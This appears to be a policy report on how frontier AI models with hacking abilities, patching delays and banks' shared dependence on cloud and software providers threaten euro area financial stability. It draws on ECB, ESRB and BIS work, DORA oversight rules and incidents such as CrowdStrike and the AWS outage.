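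Once a bank has found a flaw, it still has to fix it. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), published in July, lists the obstacles. Banks have to keep their services running and test each change before they make it. They often depend on a supplier to write the patch, or on open-source programmers who cannot keep up with the flaws AI finds. Some of their systems are so old that the designers never had security in mind.

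For a large bank, the price of the models is probably the smallest of these problems. At the BIS estimate, a bank could attack itself with Mythos Preview every day for a year for $1.8 million to $3.7 million, a small part of a large bank's technology budget. It would then need people to check the findings, repair the software and make sure that the repairs broke nothing else. Price is also a bigger problem for small banks, because the ESRB expects some costs, such as software licences and specialist staff, to be much the same whatever a bank's size.

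The testing rules have some value, because an untested update may stop a bank's payments, which is the harm the bank feared from an attacker. But banks and supervisors set the length of these tests when attackers needed weeks to build an exploit. If attackers now need hours, a long test may be riskier than a short one, even if the short one misses more mistakes.

### How quickly cheaper models caught up

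The cost argument is much stronger if the cheap models are good at hacking. The ECB study found that Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its release in April, according to EconoTimes. Only the most advanced models could handle the harder tests. American models generally led, Chinese models tended to catch up within months, and European models improved more slowly.

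The cheap models may seem to have caught up on simple tests partly because models that solve nearly all the problems in a test get similar scores, even if one of them is much better. The result shows that the cheap models have certain basic skills, but not that they are as good as Mythos.

Basic skills may be enough for many attacks, and an attacker does not need the best model to use a published exploit against an unpatched server. Taking over a large bank's network takes dozens of steps while security staff are watching, which is much more like the hard tests. The four-month lag is therefore better evidence that attacks on banks will increase than that they will be able to stop a large bank from operating.

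The price gap makes even a poor model worth trying. The first version of Mythos took over AISI's simulated network in three of ten attempts, so at the BIS estimate each takeover cost about $17,000 to $33,000. A model that costs a hundredth as much per attempt would have the same cost per takeover if it succeeded three times in a thousand. At that rate, a test of ten attempts would almost certainly show no successes.

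This calculation assumes that the cheap model fails only by chance. If it lacks the skill for a necessary step, it will fail on every attempt, and the ECB study's results on the harder tests suggest that many models still lack such skills. A bank's security staff would also probably notice a thousand failed break-ins, although an attacker can spread them over a thousand victims.

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight as well as cheap. American companies mostly keep their models on their own computers and sell access, so they can refuse requests, look for suspicious behaviour and close accounts. Anthropic could report on the attacks of 2025 because the attackers used its service. If they had downloaded an open-weight model, its maker would not have seen how they used it.

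Open-weight models have advantages for banks too. A bank can run one inside its own network, so its code stays in-house and no foreign government can cut off access overnight, as Washington did with Fable 5. The bank would still have to satisfy its risk managers, who may object to giving a Chinese model the source code of its payment system. The model would also be weaker on the harder tests than those available to the best-equipped attackers.

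At a press conference on 18 November, Vujčić said that new models make hacking easier for non-state groups, whereas geopolitical considerations can hold states back, Journal du Net reported. This was a change of emphasis for the ECB. *Cyber threats to financial stability in a complex geopolitical landscape* (Klaus and Wendelborn, 2025) had focused on attacks sponsored by states, which have more resources than criminals and may want to cause as much disruption as possible.

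Criminals usually want money, and a bank that has collapsed cannot pay a ransom. Criminals with cheap models are therefore more likely to carry out many costly attacks than to try to bring down the financial system. A gang could still bring it down by accident, for instance by locking up a system without knowing how many other banks depend on it.

### What the attack records count

The attack figures in the ECB study come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg. Its researchers collect reports from news sites, security companies and government agencies. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024.

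Under EuRepoC's *Methodik*, an incident qualifies if it has become public and has harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, which roughly means that someone read data, changed it or blocked access to it. It must also have a political side, for example because the victim or the attacker is a state body or because a politician has made the attack a public issue. Since February 2023, the researchers have also included every such attack on critical infrastructure, whoever was behind it.

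These rules exclude much of what banks worry about. EuRepoC deliberately leaves out many purely criminal attacks, including ransomware attacks on commercial companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It also leaves out foiled attacks unless the intruder got into the network at some point, according to its codebook (EuRepoC, 2023). Because these failures are missing, the database cannot be used to calculate what share of attacks succeed.

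The 2023 rule change makes the long-run trend hard to read. Before then, a criminal attack on a bank usually qualified only if it had a political side, but such attacks now qualify because finance is one of the critical sectors. According to the ECB study, the wider rules may partly explain the later rise. EuRepoC recorded 63 operations in April 2023, compared with a monthly average of 48. Its *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2024) attributes the increase since February primarily to the new rule, which it dates to March.

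Comparisons between later years avoid this problem because the same rule applies throughout. Operations against targets in the EU rose by 16% in 2024, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2024*. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) recorded a fall from 211 to 179 in 2025, the first since the pandemic. The attacks' average severity also dropped slightly, from 2.8 to 2.6 on EuRepoC's scale, and the number in the two highest grades fell from 18 to 11.

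The number of victims, however, rose from 357 to 388. The average operation hit 1.7 targets in 2024 and 2.2 in 2025, which Bendiek and colleagues link to attacks on suppliers that serve many organisations. This may be the more important trend for the financial system as a whole, because an attack that hits two banks through one supplier is closer to a systemic problem than two unrelated attacks.

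Reporting delays could explain some of the fall in 2025. Victims may discover a break-in months after it happened, and Bendiek and colleagues used data from 3 February 2026, when some attacks from the previous autumn had probably not been reported yet. Delays are a more serious problem for the ECB study. It uses data downloaded in November 2026, and Mythos appeared in April, so the months in which Mythos could have made a difference are also the months with the most missing attacks.

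The public learned of many more politically relevant break-ins over the past decade than before, but the database does not show how much of the increase comes from better reporting or from AI. Klaus and Wendelborn themselves warned in 2025 that it was probably not fully representative of the threat. Aldasoro and colleagues also cite a rise in data breaches, with a global count that jumped in 2025. But they add that such records contain more information about the type of attack than about the tools used, partly because attackers do not report their tools.

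People who follow attacks closely can sometimes offer evidence about the cause of an increase, which a count of incidents cannot establish. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that experts believed the new models were behind the recent increase, with hackers becoming "AI agent babysitters" while the software carried out the attacks. This is still the judgement of experts who see only some of the attacks.

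### A patching example

AI also shortens the time between a flaw's announcement and the first working exploit. The ESRB warned of this in July and the EU's cybersecurity agency in November, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a software maker announces a flaw and releases the patch on the same day. Attackers have an exploit after 20 days, and a bank finishes testing and installing the patch after 30, so the bank is exposed for 10 days. If attackers have the exploit after one day and the bank still takes 30 days, it is exposed for 29 days.

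| Illustrative case | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow exploit | Day 20 | Day 30 | 10 |
| Fast exploit, same patching | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 |
| Fast exploit, patching time halved | Day 1 | Day 15 | 14 |
| Fast exploit, old exposure restored | Day 1 | Day 11 | 10 |

To get back to 10 days of exposure, the bank has to install the patch by day 11. Halving its patching time would be a considerable achievement for a large organisation, but it would still leave the bank exposed for longer than before.

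The bank also has more flaws to deal with. Aldasoro and colleagues counted newly published critical flaws, the most severe category, in a US government database. The number rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. They caution that the count also depends on how much software exists and how many researchers are looking for flaws, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

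Suppose the number of flaws in our bank's software also doubles, from 10 a year to 20. With slow exploits, the bank had 10 flaws exposed for 10 days each, or 100 days in total. With fast exploits and unchanged patching, it has 20 flaws exposed for 29 days each, or 580 days. To return to 100 days, it would have to install each patch by day 6.

A bank can be exposed without anyone breaking in. While it tests a patch, it can disconnect the affected program from the internet, block the kind of traffic that the exploit needs, or watch the machine more closely. Many flaws are in systems that an outsider cannot reach. But the example includes only flaws that the software maker has announced. If an attacker finds a flaw first, the bank is exposed before a patch exists.

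### The case for the defenders

Many security researchers and AI developers expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. The people who write a program can search it for flaws before they release it, and they have the source code, which an attacker often lacks. Fixing a flaw protects everyone who installs the fix, and an attacker who has spent money on an exploit for that flaw loses the investment. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it compares Mythos with fuzzers.

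On this argument, defenders can also benefit from the cheap tools that attackers use. If developers have already used the best available model to find and fix flaws in their program, an attacker with the same model will find few that remain. The attacker then needs a better model, a much longer search or good luck. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the BIS, says AI can also help banks detect threats and respond to incidents faster, as well as find flaws faster.

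Some developers have shown that AI can help defenders. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. CPO Magazine reported that the team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had found and fixed more than 200 bugs with other AI tools before Mythos examined its code. The large American banks with early access to Mythos were also hurrying to fix dozens of weaknesses it had found, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026).

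Investors may have drawn a similar conclusion. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos, although greater cyber risk might be expected to increase demand for their products. Aldasoro and colleagues say one possible reason is that companies will use AI to defend themselves and buy less protection from others. But they say most observers attributed the fall to fear that existing security products had become obsolete, which would be bad for the banks that rely on them.

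A bank's software is harder to fix than Firefox or curl. The bank runs its own programs and those of hundreds of suppliers, and some of these programs are decades old. The original programmers may have retired, the supplier may have gone out of business, and the bank may not have the source code. AI can still find flaws in such a program, but there may be no way to fix them without risking the accounts that depend on it, so the "once fixed, always fixed" argument may not apply.

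Even when the supplier writes a patch, the bank has to install it, and euro area banks do not seem well prepared to do this quickly. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. These figures cover cyber and technology weaknesses in general, so they do not show how many banks are slow to patch. But a bank with weak technology management is unlikely to cut its patching time from 30 days to 11.

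Suppliers can also be slow, and a bank cannot install a patch that its supplier has not released, however fast its own tests are. In early December, Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

Aldasoro and colleagues also warn that companies may have too little incentive to search for software flaws. When a bank finds a flaw in software that a hundred other banks use, it pays for the search and the others share the benefit. They recommend that authorities and the industry coordinate the work. The ECB authors also want banks, AI developers, security companies and regulators to work together. Otherwise, banks may underuse AI tools even where the tools favour the defence.

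Most of the evidence that AI favours attackers concerns the next few years. Banks have old systems and slow procedures, cheap models already have basic hacking skills, and new flaws are already being discovered in large numbers. The ESRB's July paper gives attackers a "decisive short to medium-term advantage" for much the same reasons, but expects defence to improve in the long term. Like Vujčić, it gives no date for the change.

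The fixes at Firefox and curl are better evidence for the long run, because they show what a capable team can do with its own code. They do not show that the supply of flaws will run out, since programmers add new flaws as they write new code, and a better model may find old ones that its predecessors missed. Aldasoro and colleagues consider it an open question whether the pace of fixes will stay high or fall. If Firefox's developers find fewer and fewer flaws even as the models improve, defenders will have good reason to think they are winning. Even then, a bank that still runs a forty-year-old payment program will have to replace it before it can benefit.

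## Failures at technology providers that many banks share

The second half of Vujčić's warning was that a single fault at a shared technology provider can stop many banks at once. A bank that replaces a forty-year-old payment program will often rent the new one from an outside company that also serves its competitors. The new program may be much safer and still worry a central bank more, because the old one mainly endangered the bank that owned it.

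### How much banks depend on the same companies

Each year the ECB reviews the outsourcing contracts of the banks it supervises. Its *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), which uses figures from the end of 2023, found that half of the money these banks spent on outside companies for critical services went to 30 providers. Some of the 30 may not be technology companies, since technology accounted for 47% of the outsourcing budget and some of the rest went to services such as payments and cash handling.

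Nearly all the banks used cloud services for critical functions. They spent an average of about €57 million on the cloud, 13.5% more than the year before.

Banks told the ECB that 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced would be difficult or impossible to move to another provider. They would also struggle to bring 95% of those functions back in-house. So for roughly 78% of all outsourced critical functions, a bank would have no easy alternative if its provider failed permanently.

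A bank can also depend on a company it has never dealt with, because the average contract involves four subcontractors. For example, a bank might hire two software suppliers so that one can cover if the other fails, and then discover that both run on the same cloud.

The share of critical technology contracts with providers outside the EU rose from 22% to 27% in a year. The 27% figure probably understates the dependence on foreign companies, since American cloud companies often serve European customers through European subsidiaries. In the study it published on the day of Vujčić's speech, the ECB said that a few large non-EU providers do much of banks' outsourced technology work, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

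### How often providers fail

The same study found that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at a third-party provider. It counts breakdowns as well as attacks as cyber incidents. Malicious actions caused a relatively small share of the major incidents, and most major incidents did little damage. The figures on causes run from the beginning of 2025 to September 2026, so they include the first months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The share caused by malicious actions could have risen in those months and still be small over the whole period.

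The figure is higher for the EU's financial sector as a whole. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), by the three EU bodies responsible for banking, insurance and securities markets, counted 3,383 major incidents in 2025. Failures at third parties caused 29% of them. This count covers insurers, funds and stock exchanges as well as banks, and its "third parties" include other financial firms and infrastructure operators, which may explain the difference. Only 10% of the incidents involved cybersecurity. A third of the attacks were attempts to flood a website with traffic until it stopped working, which doesn't require breaking in.

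Neither figure shows whether providers are more or less reliable than banks. Outside companies that caused a fifth of a bank's incidents would look more reliable than the bank if they ran half of its systems, but less reliable if they ran a tenth.

The total of 3,383 incidents also counts some failures more than once, because every firm that suffers a major disruption has to report it. One fault at a company that serves many small banks can produce dozens of reports.

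Most of the incidents did modest damage. Almost 60% affected fewer than a thousand clients, if any, and fewer than 18% affected other financial firms. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms found the problems quickly and contained them. But systemic risk lies in the few larger incidents. About 8% of all incidents affected more than ten countries, and 30 incidents disrupted over a million transactions each.

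The report also cites a survey that comes closer than most evidence to measuring whether attacks on banks succeed. In autumn 2025, 28% of responding banks had suffered at least one successful attack that led to a major incident, down from 35% in the previous round, so banks were apparently coping with attacks before Mythos.

### ION, January 2023

On 31 January 2023, criminals used LockBit ransomware to lock systems at ION Cleared Derivatives, part of the financial software group ION. Clients used its software to process trades in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or a share index. The attack affected 42 clients, including the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo.

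Staff at some of these firms went back to spreadsheets and matched trades by hand. ION began reconnecting clients after about a week. The American derivatives regulator could not get accurate data from some firms, so it went three weeks without publishing its weekly report on traders' positions.

Trading continued because the attack did not reach the exchanges or the clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and guarantee the deal. The US Treasury said the trouble was confined to a few small and mid-sized firms. Calm markets may also have helped. If prices had been falling sharply, a broker that could not work out what its clients owed might have let a client run up losses the client could not pay.

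No public account gives AI any part in the attack.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an intruder. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small update to help the software recognise a type of attack. The update made the program try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and because the program ran deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the update through.

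Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, but it did not count the companies affected, so there is no comparable total for banks. India's central bank found minor disruption at ten banks and finance companies. Capitec customers in South Africa lost access to services for part of the day. The ESRB cites estimates that the incident cost the 500 largest American companies alone more than $5 billion.

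CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't help computers that had already crashed. Someone usually had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. About 99% were working again ten days later.

The financial system coped because the fault hit only Windows computers, and many banks run their central account systems on other kinds of machine. Firms also knew within hours what was wrong and how to fix it, and had no reason to fear that someone had stolen or altered their data.

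AI did not cause the failure, but similar ones could become more common as defenders hurry to keep up with attackers who use AI. The ESRB mentions CrowdStrike while warning that banks will have to patch critical systems often and fast, which makes accidental outages more likely. CrowdStrike had sent its update to everyone at once, and has since started releasing such updates in stages. This is sensible, but the last customers to receive an update wait longer for protection. A provider that expects attackers to have a working exploit within hours will be tempted to send the update to everyone at once.

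### C-Edge, July 2024

Twelve days later, ransomware struck C-Edge Technologies, which runs banking systems for small Indian banks. Tata Consultancy Services and State Bank of India owned the company jointly. To stop the attack spreading, the National Payments Corporation of India, which operates the country's retail payment networks, cut C-Edge off from them on 31 July. Customers of about 300 small banks could not withdraw money from cash machines or make instant payments.

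The payments corporation reconnected C-Edge the next day, after outside investigators had checked its systems. The disruption was barely noticeable nationally, mainly because the 300 banks handled only about 0.5% of India's payments by volume, but villagers whose only bank was among them presumably noticed it.

The security company CloudSEK traced the attack to a badly configured server at one of C-Edge's partners, with a flaw for which a patch had been available since January. If CloudSEK is right, the attackers had six months to use a published flaw and needed no AI. An AI model that builds exploits within hours would have made little difference to this victim, but it would matter far more to a provider that installs its patches within three weeks.

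### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest cloud provider. On 20 October 2025, two copies of a program that maintained internet addresses for one of its databases in Virginia interfered with each other. One was running late and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old set, which left the database with no address. Other AWS services could not connect to it and began to fail.

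Engineers repaired the address in under three hours, but the knock-on failures took about 15 hours to clear. AWS's account of the incident does not include the number of banks affected. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble with online banking, and in the United States the payment app Venmo and the brokers Robinhood and Coinbase had problems.

The program at fault was ordinary automation with a timing bug, not AI. The outage was mostly an inconvenience for the financial system because it hit one AWS region, destroyed no data and ended within a day. But it also affected Lloyds customers in Britain, most of whom probably didn't know that their bank depended on a database in Virginia.

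### Why none of these became a financial crisis

The ECB said in its November study that no cyber incident had yet become systemic in the euro area's banking system, EconoTimes reported. The four failures suggest some reasons why: the victims were small, other firms could do the work, or the service came back before the delay did lasting harm.

The ECB and the euro area's national central banks run T2, the system through which banks settle large payments with one another. No other provider could easily take its place. On 27 February 2025 a storage component failed in a way that, according to the European Supervisory Authorities, nobody had seen in similar systems anywhere in the world. T2 was down for about ten hours until the central banks switched to a second site, and some people received their salaries and pensions late. Banks can evidently survive an outage of that length, but this one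 doesn't show whether they could survive ten days without T2.

A payment can also fail when the bank's own systems are working. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the large banks' data centres ran on generators, but shops couldn't take cards because the terminals ran out of battery or lost their connection. This makes the ECB's suggestion in November that people keep enough cash at home seem more reasonable.

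All these services came back with their data largely intact. An attacker who wanted to do more damage could target the data and the backups, leaving the bank nothing reliable to restore. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which the ECB counts among the few real cyber crises, was somewhat similar. The attackers, whom several governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to banks and companies far outside Ukraine, and victims could not unlock their files even if they paid. NotPetya spread through a trusted update, as CrowdStrike's mistake did, but the attackers intended harm, and they did not need AI. With AI, a less capable group might find a way into a supplier's update system, though AI would not give that group a reason to destroy banks instead of stealing from them.

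### One provider or a hundred

Suppose 100 banks each run their own systems, and each has a 1% chance of a severe outage in any year. If the outages are independent, we can expect an average of one a year. The chance that ten or more banks have an outage in the same year is about one in 13 million, and the chance that all 100 do is practically zero.

If all 100 banks move to a single provider with a 0.5% chance of a severe outage each year, the average number of bank outages falls by half, and every bank can truthfully tell its supervisor that it has become safer. But when the provider fails, once in 200 years on average, all 100 banks have an outage at the same time.

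| Illustrative arrangement | Average bank outages per year | Failure of all 100 banks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate systems, 1% chance each | 1 | Practically never |
| One shared provider, 0.5% chance | 0.5 | Once in 200 years |
| Two providers with 50 banks each, 0.5% chance each | 0.5 | Both providers in the same year: once in 40,000 years |

Whether sharing a provider is better depends on how much more harm a joint failure does than a single bank's outage. Separate systems lead to one bank outage every year, or 200 in 200 years, while the shared provider has one joint failure in the same period. The total harm is equal if the joint failure does 200 times as much harm as a single outage, or twice as much per bank. If it does more, the shared provider is the worse choice even though it fails less often.

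Twice as much harm per bank does not seem like a lot. When one bank is down, its customers can often pay with a card from another bank, and its business partners can wait a day for their money. A second card doesn't help if all the banks are down, and depositors may also start to lose confidence in banks generally. But the joint failure could easily do less harm if the provider's outages last an hour and a bank's own outages last a week.

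With two providers, half the banks would still go down about once a century, but the other half could keep paying people. This looks like an excellent compromise in the table, but the figure of 40,000 years depends on the providers failing independently. Two cloud companies may use the same open-source program, and a model that finds a flaw in it could get into both.

The same objection applies to the 100 separate systems. The ESRB points out that financial firms use much the same technology, so one flaw can lead to a cluster of successful attacks. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers that companies ran in their own offices, so a bank that leaves the cloud can still fail at the same time as other firms.

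### The case for the big providers

The 0.5% in the example was invented, but the ECB partly shares the view that large providers are safer than banks. In its guide to outsourcing cloud services, the ECB (2025) credits cloud providers with up-to-date security technology, data backups and disaster recovery arrangements, and compares these favourably with banks' internal systems. A small bank with a handful of security staff cannot match the security of a company that employs thousands.

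AI strengthens this argument. The ECB's November study noted that large providers may get privileged access to the most advanced models and have the people to use them well. A cloud company can also install a fix in the systems it runs without waiting for each customer to do so. The banks' own record does little to counter the argument, although some of the weaknesses Walker reported may lie in how banks manage their providers.

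Even a provider that is safer than each of its customers can endanger all of them at once. It is also a more attractive target. An attacker who would not spend a million dollars to break into one savings bank might spend it to reach 300 of them. The provider's chance of failure may therefore rise as more banks join, which the example did not include.

Banks can prepare by working out which providers they share, keeping a way to run their most important services without them, and practising the switch. This is better than moving everything back in-house, which would be a bad idea for most banks. The ECB recommended in November that authorities and firms map their supply chains and regularly test joint emergency plans.

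### What DORA requires of banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act puts several of these responses into law. Banks and most other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology providers, consider concentration risk before they sign one, and plan how they would leave a provider that supports a critical function.

They also have to report major incidents. The first notice is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. A fuller report follows within another 72 hours, and a final one within a month after that. National authorities pass the details to the ECB and the European Supervisory Authorities. If 40 banks in six countries report trouble on the same morning, supervisors should be able to see that they share a provider.

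Firms must test the systems behind their critical functions every year. At least once every three years, firms selected by the authorities must also have hired experts attack their live systems using the methods of real criminals or spies. The exercise can include a provider's systems. At the current rate of progress, AI could change a great deal between these exercises. A bank tested in early 2026 would have faced testers without Mythos and might not have another such test until 2029.

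DORA does not limit how many banks may use the same provider. Each bank considers its own dependence, and the largest and best-defended cloud company may well be the right choice for each bank individually, but it is dangerous for all of them to choose it.

The registers were meant to make this visible, but the ESRB warns that they may miss open-source components and suppliers further down the chain, and that some firms do not have to keep a register.

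### Which providers the EU oversees, and how

According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, DORA's definition of a technology provider includes any outside company that supplies a financial firm with services such as cloud computing, software, data analytics or networks. Only providers that the European Supervisory Authorities designate as critical come under direct EU oversight, and one of the three authorities serves as lead overseer for each.

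The authorities consider four criteria: how badly a large failure at a provider would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The authorities gathered the registers in April and May 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. They published the first list, of 19 companies, that November in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

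The EU's list of critical technology providers includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. The rest include data centre companies such as Equinix, consultancies such as Accenture, and suppliers of financial data such as Bloomberg. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes a similar mix of cloud, data centre, network and specialist financial technology companies.

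The list, which came four weeks after the AWS outage, included AWS and Tata Consultancy Services, the part-owner of C-Edge, but not CrowdStrike or ION. So two of the four failures described above happened at companies that the EU's overseers would not have been watching even if the list had existed at the time. The omissions were not necessarily mistakes, since a company can cause a great deal of trouble without being the hardest to replace.

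An overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. If a provider refuses, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The total is at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover, which is large but manageable for a cloud company. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the country concerned does not object.

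The overseer has less power to make the provider fix its weaknesses. It can recommend, for example, that a cloud company separate two systems so that they cannot fail together. The company has 60 days to say it will comply or explain why it won't. If it refuses, the overseer can say so publicly, but cannot fine it for ignoring the recommendation.

As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend their use of the provider or end their contracts. This threat is hard to believe because, according to ECB figures, banks consider 82% of their outsourced critical functions difficult or impossible to move. An order to leave a big cloud provider within weeks could cause the disruption that the authorities want to prevent, and the provider knows this. Publicity and pressure from customers will probably achieve more.

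DORA also lets financial firms keep using a critical provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. The subsidiary gives overseers a contact in Europe, but the engineers and source code can stay elsewhere, and the parent company is still subject to the laws of its own country.

DORA's oversight also does not cover everything that banks share. The law treats central banks differently when they run payment systems, so its rules for critical providers would not have applied to the T2 failure.

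### Whether AI developers come under these rules

An AI company that sells a bank access to its model over the internet provides a technology service, so the bank must record the contract in its register and plan for the service failing. Overseers directly supervise only designated providers, and the November 2025 list included no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. It did include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell AI models through their clouds. An overseer could therefore ask Microsoft how it keeps an AI service running for banks, but would have no such power over a specialist developer whose model Microsoft sells.

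Open-weight models fit the rules least well. A bank that downloads one and runs it on its own computers may have no contract with the developer. The developer cannot switch the model off, which removes one danger, but it also does not owe the bank a warning or a fix when someone finds a weakness. If fifty banks use the same model this way, the registers may not show it.

The EU's AI Act covers developers more directly. The ESRB notes that it applies to general-purpose models on the EU market wherever the developer is based, and that it imposes extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". In the Act, this term means serious, large-scale harm from a very capable model, whether or not banks are involved. The extra duties include assessing the risks and protecting the model against theft, but they don't prevent a developer from suddenly ending its service to European customers.

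### The new dependence on AI suppliers

Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to assess borrowers, detect fraud and manage investments, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The ECB research it describes found that firms using the same technology for different tasks could still share a risk. For example, if one bank uses a supplier's model to answer customers and another uses it to approve loans, an outage at the supplier would stop both services.

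A shared model can fail while every computer is working normally, which makes the failure harder to notice than a cloud outage. If 100 banks checked card payments with software built on the same model, and an update made the model treat ordinary supermarket purchases as suspicious, shoppers across Europe would have their cards refused. Each bank would first look for the fault in its own systems. A criminal who discovered a kind of payment that the model always approved could use it at all 100 banks.

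Using AI often deepens banks' dependence on cloud companies, because banks tend to reach AI models through the same few companies that already store their data. If AWS fails, a bank may lose both its payment app and the AI tool that its engineers would have used to find the problem.

A bank can line up a second AI supplier as a precaution, but to switch models it has to test the new one on its own tasks, rewrite its instructions and persuade its risk managers that the answers are still good enough. For defence against the most capable attackers, it may have only two or three models to choose from, most or all of them American. When the US government's order cut off Fable 5 in June, a bank that used AI only to draft letters could easily have used an older model instead. A bank that relied on the newest model to find security flaws before criminals did would have had to use a weaker one or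 pay people to do the work, if it still employed anyone with the skills.

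## The European Systemic Risk Board's warning: how a cyberattack could become a financial crisis

On 25 June 2026, thirteen days after a US government order cut European banks off from Fable 5, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) adopted a formal warning about AI and cyberattacks. It published the warning on 7 July with a longer note explaining its reasoning. Vujčić later said that AI's cyber capabilities endanger the whole financial system, and these two documents are the fullest official attempt to explain how.

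### What the warning is and whom it addresses

The ESRB issues a warning when it identifies a significant systemic risk, and can add a recommendation if it wants particular remedies. It does not supervise banks and cannot give them orders. Authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not, but a warning alone does not require them to do either.

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is "of a general nature", so it has no named addressee. The ESRB's General Board addresses its own members, other financial authorities, and the companies and public bodies that run payment systems. The members include the ECB, the national central banks, supervisors and the European Commission, so the board was largely warning the organisations that belong to it. Vujčić also sits on the board. His November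 speech repeated a view that the board had already adopted, and should not count as an independent opinion.

The ESRB's press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) reported that the board had rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June, up from "elevated" in March. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview between the two ratings. In the note, the ESRB uses Mythos and a cyber version of GPT-5.5 as its examples, includes data up to 1 June, and concedes that there is little data on how such models perform in the real world. The higher rating therefore seems to reflect the models' performance in tests more than any change in attacks on banks.

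### What the board found and what it asked for

Banks cannot fix every software flaw at once, so they fix the most severe first and leave the minor ones for later. The ESRB gives two reasons why this may stop working. AI may find so many critical flaws in a short time that banks have to leave some open or install patches without proper testing. AI can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so an attacker may get in through flaws that a bank had left for later.

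The ESRB says that if many institutions have this trouble at the same time, the result could be a permanent increase in systemic cyber risk, and that no fully effective remedy currently exists. The word "permanent" is hard to reconcile with another passage of the warning, in which the board expects AI to strengthen defences over the next few years and calls the period until then transitional.

Besides the attackers' cost advantage, the board was worried about the gap between countries with leading AI companies and those without, and the gap between rich institutions and small ones. The second gap matters to large banks too, because the weakest institution in a chain of payments can cause trouble for the others.

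The board's most specific request is for measures that give the EU and all its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new frontier models. It argues that access for only some countries or some kinds of institution would split the EU's single market in finance. It also wants operators of payment systems to review their defences, supervisors to make sure banks' boards take the matter seriously, and AI companies, software makers and open-source programmers to work with the authorities. It set no deadlines of its own and named no sums, but promised to reassess the risk every quarter.

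The first reactions came mostly from the ESRB's own members. The European Supervisory Authorities supported the warning and said they were working with national authorities to clarify what they expect of firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The Central Bank of Cyprus told the institutions it supervises to strengthen their defences, the Cyprus Mail reported. In *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats*, Bank of Finland governor Rehn called the warning a new phase in thinking about financial stability, which had traditionally focused on matters such as banks' capital and debt.

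A similar warning came from outside the EU at the end of August. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis, wrote to their finance ministers and central bank governors. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. He asked firms to prepare for disruption at several of them at once. His warning is better confirmation than a speech by an ESRB member, though he was presumably looking at the same few models and tests.

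Slow progress since then has frustrated people. In early December, Clancy reported calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require software makers to deal with flaws throughout a product's life, but it does not apply in full until December 2027. On 4 December the ESRB issued another warning, according to the Greek news site iefimerida, which ran the story under a headline about a "triple shock" to Europe's financial system, with cyberattacks and AI among the causes.

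### Three invented stories

An appendix to the note contains three hypothetical scenarios, in order of severity. The ESRB does not estimate how likely any of them is and describes them as simplified examples for discussion.

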